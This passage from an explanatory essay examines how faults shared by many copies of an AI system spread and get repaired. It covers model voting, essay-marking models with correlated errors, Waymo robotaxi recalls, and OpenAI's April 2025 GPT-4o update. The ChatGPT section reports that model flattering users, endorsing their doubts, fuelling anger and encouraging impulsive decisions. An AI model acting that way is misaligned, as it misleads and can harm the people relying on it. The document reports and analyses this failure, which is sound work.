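| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1 in a billion | practically never |
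| 90% | 10% | 0.14% | 1 in 43 million |
| 60% | 40% | 23% | 4% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 60% | 77% | 96% |

If each run is right 99.9% of the time, requiring a three-vote lead gives a 99.9% chance of completing all the moves and usually takes only three votes per move. But when most runs get a step wrong, voting makes the error more likely, as it does when most professionals would misjudge a case. One step like the one in the last row would cut the chance of solving the whole puzzle to 23%, however reliable the other steps were.

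MAKER came fairly close to this problem once. One step took 18 votes, far more than any other, because some runs read a pile upside down and moved disk 13 when they should have moved disk 2. Those runs wrote the resulting pile in two different ways, so MAKER split their votes between two wrong answers, which can only have helped the right one. Meyerson and colleagues saw no obvious reason why a few steps were so much harder than the rest. They suggest rewording the question for some runs, in case one wording misleads them all.

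Discarding suspect answers also made the votes more independent. Very long answers were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. The very long answers were rare, so removing them hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the researchers supplied the strategy and every step has one right answer. Handling a claim is only partly like this. Adding up a bill has one right answer, as moving a disk does, but every run might misread the policy on foreign hospitals in the same way. The system described earlier always gets 60 claims wrong and gets another 80 wrong half the time. Voting would not reduce its expected number of errors, because those claims are at 0% and 50% in the table, where voting doesn't change the chance of a right answer.

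A vote that takes many runs to settle is still a useful warning, like any disagreement between repeated runs. If runs are right half the time, reaching a three-vote lead takes nine votes on average, so an insurer could send a claim to a person if no answer has won after three or four votes.

### Three companies' models marking the same essays

Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested how much combining models from different companies helps on real professional work. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology assignments from three British universities out of 100. The researchers used 153 of the assignments to choose instructions for each model and to weight the models' marks, and the other 608 to test the results. The table shows the average distance from the human mark, in points.

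| University | Best model | Worst model | Weighted average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 5.0 | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 8.3 | 8.6 | 8.3 |
| Nottingham | 5.1 | 5.9 | 5.2 |

Averaging the models didn't beat the best single model at any university. But a different model was best at each one, so the average is a sensible choice for a university that doesn't know which model to trust.

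Averaging the models' marks helped so little because the models made similar errors. All three gave marks too close to the middle, so a ten-point gap between two students' human marks shrank to about three points. First-class work lost about 12 points on average. On 63.4% of assignments, all three models were too harsh or all three were too generous. If their errors had been unrelated, this would have happened on 18.8% of assignments. Marking an assignment again with the same model gave almost the same mark, so extra runs would not have helped either.

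Some of this shared error may come from mistakes in the human marks, as with the résumé ratings. Earlier studies found correlations between pairs of human markers as low as 0.47, so human marks are an imperfect standard for measuring error.

Corsi and colleagues removed part of the error by comparing the models' marks with known marks. Adding 3.9 points to every mark from Claude cut its average error from 7.4 to 6.7 points. Restoring the full spread of marks was harder, because stretching the scale also enlarged the models' other errors.

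### Training systems not to share errors

Training models on people's preferences may increase the overlap in their errors. Begin and colleagues compared open models before and after this training and found that the error correlation between copies of the same model rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for a larger one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that the correlation among judges built from three small models fell slightly after a related method of training, from 0.17 to 0.15. Both results can be right, because the first is for copies of one model and the second is mostly for different models.

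Cohen and colleagues worked out when a developer can train several models on one dataset without all of them failing on the same case. Their theory covers yes-or-no decisions with a fixed right answer, and assumes that the training cases are a random sample of the cases the models will face. It also requires a "replicable" training method. A method is replicable if two models trained on different samples, with the same random choices during training, have at most a small chance, *ρ*, of giving different answers on any given case.

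It seems odd that consistency should produce variety. But if the choice of sample hardly affects the answer, a failure must usually come from the random choices made in training, which is the kind of failure that retraining can fix. Suppose one model fails on a case with probability *q*, which must be below 50%. Cohen and colleagues prove that *k* models trained on the same sample all fail on it with probability at most

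(2*q* + √*ρ*)ᵏ,

for at least a share 1 − √*ρ* of possible samples. If *q* is 5% and *ρ* is 0.0001, three models will all fail at most 0.13% of the time, for at least 99% of samples.

This requires an enormous amount of data, because the amount needed grows roughly with 1/*ρ*². A developer who trained three models on three separate samples would need only three times as much data as for one model, and all three would fail together 0.0125% of the time. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend separate samples unless the developer needs replicability for another reason.

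A shared foundation model can undo the benefit of separate samples. Suppose one foundation model in ten causes every system built on it to fail on a certain kind of case. Three systems built on three independent foundation models will all fail on 0.1% of such cases on average. If the three systems share one foundation model, they will all fail on 10% on average. The theory doesn't yet cover systems that write text, and buyers can't assume that rival language models are independent in the way it describes.

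### Checks of a different kind

Some checks don't depend on a model's judgment. If an AI writes a program, someone can run it on inputs with known outputs. Passing shows only that the program works on those inputs. In the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment, 21 of the 48 AI-written programs that passed the entry tests later failed on rare inputs. Tests also miss a misunderstanding of the task if the same model writes both the program and the tests.

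The testing software can be wrong too. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a program that read an AI judge's verdicts by looking for the word "correct". Because "incorrect" contains that word, the program counted every wrong answer as right, and a small model appeared to have perfect accuracy. The researchers noticed the error because they had already read some of the model's wrong answers.

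A formal proof covers every input that meets its assumptions, and proof-checking software will reject a false step however convincing it looks. But the proof establishes only the statement someone chose to prove. A proof that a program never pays more than the policy limit is no help if the limit is wrong. The assumptions can also be false. In 2006, the software engineer Joshua Bloch reported that a standard search routine, which a well-known textbook had proved correct, failed on lists of more than about a billion items because the proof assumed that numbers could be any size, while the computer's numbers had a maximum.

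Physical measurement can catch errors that every model shares. A biopsy can show that a spot on a scan is harmless even if ten models called it cancer. But nobody takes a biopsy of a spot that the models failed to report, so this check finds false alarms much more easily than missed cancers. Instruments also need calibration, and a measurement may come too late to change the decision.

Looking something up in a trusted record is often the easiest check. It immediately exposes an invented court case, but it doesn't expose a false summary of a real one. Records can also be incomplete. If a patient's file lists no allergies, the patient may have none, or nobody may have asked.

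Checks like these miss errors of interpretation, and a second AI system is likely to make the same ones. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 claims. Sixty are wrong sums, wrong dates or references to policy clauses that don't exist, and software catches them all. The other 40 are misreadings of what the policy covers. If a second AI system repeats three-quarters of those, it will expose ten and miss 30. Errors would then remain in 0.3% of claims, more than the 0.2% that got past review in the earlier example of a person's work.

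## What happens when every copy in service has the same fault

If neither a reviewer nor a second system catches a shared fault, it stays in every copy until someone notices the damage. Supporters of the stricter standard see this as a special danger of AI, while opponents answer that the developer can correct every copy at once. Waymo's driverless taxis are a good test of both claims because thousands run on much the same software and regulators publish reports on what goes wrong.

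### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car that was unsure would wait for a remote worker to confirm that it could go, a precaution Waymo had introduced in its early days.

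Waymo (2026) later gave California's utilities regulator a timeline. The cars had little trouble for the first five hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal, replies slowed down, and some cars sat waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of all the stops.

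People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA. It also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. (Its figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis seems to confuse stops with cars.)

On an ordinary day, a remote worker would have answered each car promptly. The cars failed together because they all needed the same workers at once, much as a burst of failures at the clinics overwhelmed the repair team. Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, who studies self-driving car safety, blamed operational management rather than the cars' software. Testing one car at a thousand dark traffic lights on different days would probably have missed the problem.

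By the end of January, Waymo had added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area had lost power. A Waymo director told a city hearing in March that cars in such an area would no longer need to send requests about dark traffic lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). That should shorten the queue of requests, but it also removes a check that might have stopped a car from crossing when it shouldn't, and the change won't be properly tested until another power cut of that size.

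### School buses

In August 2025, Waymo changed how its software predicts what other road users will do. Some cars with the new version stopped for a school bus with flashing lights, calculated that they were in its way, and drove on while the lights were still flashing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, lists 3,067 cars with this fault.

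Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring on 22 September. Engineers traced the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and every car had corrected software by 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The December recall was a formal notice of a repair Waymo had already made.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a single incident in which a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA reasoned that there had probably been other such incidents. A shared fault is easier to recognise in this way because one car's mistake is evidence about all the rest, while one human driver's mistake is much weaker evidence about other drivers.

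It isn't clear how well the repair worked. Waymo said the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, and it refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But cameras on Austin's buses kept recording violations after the recall and had caught 23 by late January, Education Week (2026) reported. The radio station Talk1370 reported another on 25 March. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the repair was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

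The repair could still have removed most of the danger. Suppose there were 10 incidents in the two months before it and 15 in the ten months after. Most would have come after the repair, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 5 to 1.5. The real totals are confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which also quotes Waymo as saying it has had no citations since March.

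A later failure can also have a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin on 12 January. A Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote worker a question: was it a school bus with active signals? The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. The November update may have fixed the original fault, but a failed human check then led to the same violation.

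Five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning. Surveys of American school bus drivers suggest that human drivers make around 40 million illegal passes a year, or roughly one for every 80,000 miles they drive. At that rate, a fleet covering two million miles a week would pass about 25 buses illegally each week. The comparison is very rough, since much human driving is on roads or at times without school buses, but it makes Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers at least plausible. Unlike Waymo's violations, though, those by human drivers could not all be reduced within two months by a software update.

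### Closed freeway lanes

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 cases in which Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones that spring. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Twelve of the 13 entries came on just two days, an example of correlated errors between copies.

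Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of entries. In June it updated all 3,871 cars to recognise construction zones better and give them more weight relative to other hazards. It began allowing the cars back on freeways on 25 June.

Waymo cars kept entering closed lanes after the repair, eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three times on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The next day, a Waymo car drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways on 11 November (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all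 five areas that had them, including three outside California (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

By the end of November, Waymo had issued two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One was for the closed lanes, and the other was for cars that didn't stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Rivers reports that one of the problems still had no fix. Waymo's remedy for closed lanes, for now, is to keep the cars off freeways.

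Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 entries that autumn. The June repair may also have made entries rarer. To find out, we would need to know how many closures the cars encountered before and after the repair, and how many they handled correctly.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo's count includes any injury crashes caused by faults shared by the whole fleet.

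The best-known outside check is a 2024 study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo of insurance claims. In 25.3 million miles, Waymo had two bodily injury claims, against about 26 for human drivers over the same distance. The human figures came from Swiss Re's records, but Waymo employees helped write the study, so it is only partly independent.

So far, shared faults haven't come close to cancelling out the cars' advantage in injuries. But a count of injury crashes leaves out incidents such as delaying an ambulance or illegally passing a bus without hitting anyone. Waymo's analysis also ends before the freeway entries of autumn 2026. And an average over all roads could hide poor performance in a rare situation such as a lane closure.

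The number of miles is also less reassuring about rare events that affect every car. If a large earthquake would stop the whole fleet, 270 million miles driven without one wouldn't show that. The 82% also doesn't show how much fleet-wide repair has achieved, since the cars may be safer mainly because they eliminate drunk driving, speeding and phone use. Comparing crash rates from one software version to the next would show the effect of repairs.

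### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

A fault in a language model can spread much further. OpenAI described one in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Over 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

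OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The new version did well on the company's standard tests, and users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release.

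By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring and user feedback, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI gave no figure for the harm, and it would be hard to produce one. A car in a closed lane is obvious to anyone nearby, but someone who gets an agreeable answer from a chatbot has no reason to report it. Even if only one user in 100,000 made a damaging decision because of the update, that would be 5,000 people.

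Nothing could make every financial adviser in a country start flattering clients within two days, or make them all stop within the next week. A profession can share a mistake, as doctors did about babies' sleeping position, but that mistake took years to spread and years more to correct.

### Limiting the harm and repairing the fault

A company can restrict every copy of a system before it knows how to fix the fault. When an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded road on 20 April 2026, Waymo changed its operations the same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*. It tightened the weather limits for 3,791 cars and updated their maps, but was still developing the lasting fix when NHTSA acknowledged the recall.

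The table compares the six cases. Times run from the first known failure, except that the power cut is timed from the surge in requests and the ChatGPT update from the start of its release.

| Fault | Copies affected | Time until the company or a regulator limited the harm | Time until every copy had a repair | Did the repair hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut | 829 cars in the area | 55 minutes | Within six weeks | Unknown |
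| School buses | 3,067 cars | No restriction before the repair | Eight weeks | Disputed |
| Flooded roads | 3,791 cars | Same day | Still in development at the time of the recall | Too early to say |
| Freeway closures, spring | 3,871 cars | At least nine days | 11 weeks | No, similar entries by October |
| Freeway closures, autumn | 4,488 cars | About six weeks | No repair by 30 November | Too early to say |
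| ChatGPT flattery | About 500 million weekly users | Three days | Five days | Yes, for that version |

OpenAI could repair ChatGPT in days because it still had a version without the fault. Waymo had no such version for roadworks, since its spring recall covered software going back to March 2022. Its engineers had to develop a new capability, which took longer and worked less well. Fleet-wide repair is therefore most dependable when an update has broken something that used to work. When a system has never handled a situation properly, the dependable remedy is to keep every copy away from that situation, although passengers then lose the service.

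### Failures at once and failures over months

The power cut caused many failures in a few hours. The ambulance had already lost its 40 minutes by the time of the repair, which could only help in the next power cut. When a fault causes its harm this quickly, a company has to limit the damage beforehand, by keeping enough staff for a surge or by releasing an update to a small share of users first. The ChatGPT update reached everyone within two days. If OpenAI had released it to only 1% of users for the first week, about 5 million people would have encountered the fault instead of hundreds of millions. But slow releases also delay repairs, so a company might want to release new features slowly and urgent corrections quickly.

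The school-bus fault caused incidents one at a time, in different places over several weeks. Each incident was about as dangerous as one caused by a human driver, and no emergency service had to deal with hundreds at once. For faults like this, the total harm depends on how often each copy fails, how many copies there are, and how long the fault lasts.

Suppose a fault makes a self-driving car commit a dangerous violation once in every 10,000 days of driving. A human driver with the same habit would commit one about every 27 years, so nobody would notice a pattern. A fleet of 4,000 cars would commit one every two and a half days, and the company might find the cause within weeks. If it repairs every car after 60 days, the fleet will have committed 24 violations. If 4,000 human drivers have the same habit and nobody can correct them all, they will commit 146 violations a year indefinitely.

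The comparison changes if people don't have the fault, because the machines then cause 24 violations that people would not have committed. It also changes if repairs fail or updates keep introducing new faults. Seven new faults a year would cause 168 violations, more than the drivers' one permanent habit does.

### The records that would settle it

To work out whether fleet-wide failure or fleet-wide repair has the larger effect, researchers would need a record of every shared fault, including minor ones that never led to a recall. For each fault, they would need the dates it entered service and first caused a failure, and the dates of any restriction and repair. They would also need to know how often the system faced the relevant situation before and after the repair. For school buses, that means counting every stopped bus the cars met, including those they didn't pass. Bus cameras could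 supply the same figures for human drivers on the same streets.

The record would also have to include harm other than crashes, such as delays to emergency vehicles. Researchers could then add up the harm each fault caused before it was fixed, subtract the harm people would have caused in the same situations, and see whether the balance improves from year to year.

Companies already hold much of this information. Waymo knew how many long stops its cars had made during the power cut. It first claimed the figure was confidential, then chose to release it. According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives still declined at the March hearing to tell the city how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers the company had for each car.

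Even complete records would leave the risk of the worst events uncertain. A few years of data can show how often a fleet makes ordinary mistakes, but may include only one power cut that darkens a third of a city and perhaps no event that stops every car in the country. Regulators would have to estimate that risk in other ways, such as simulating a city-wide emergency with the whole fleet and its remote staff.
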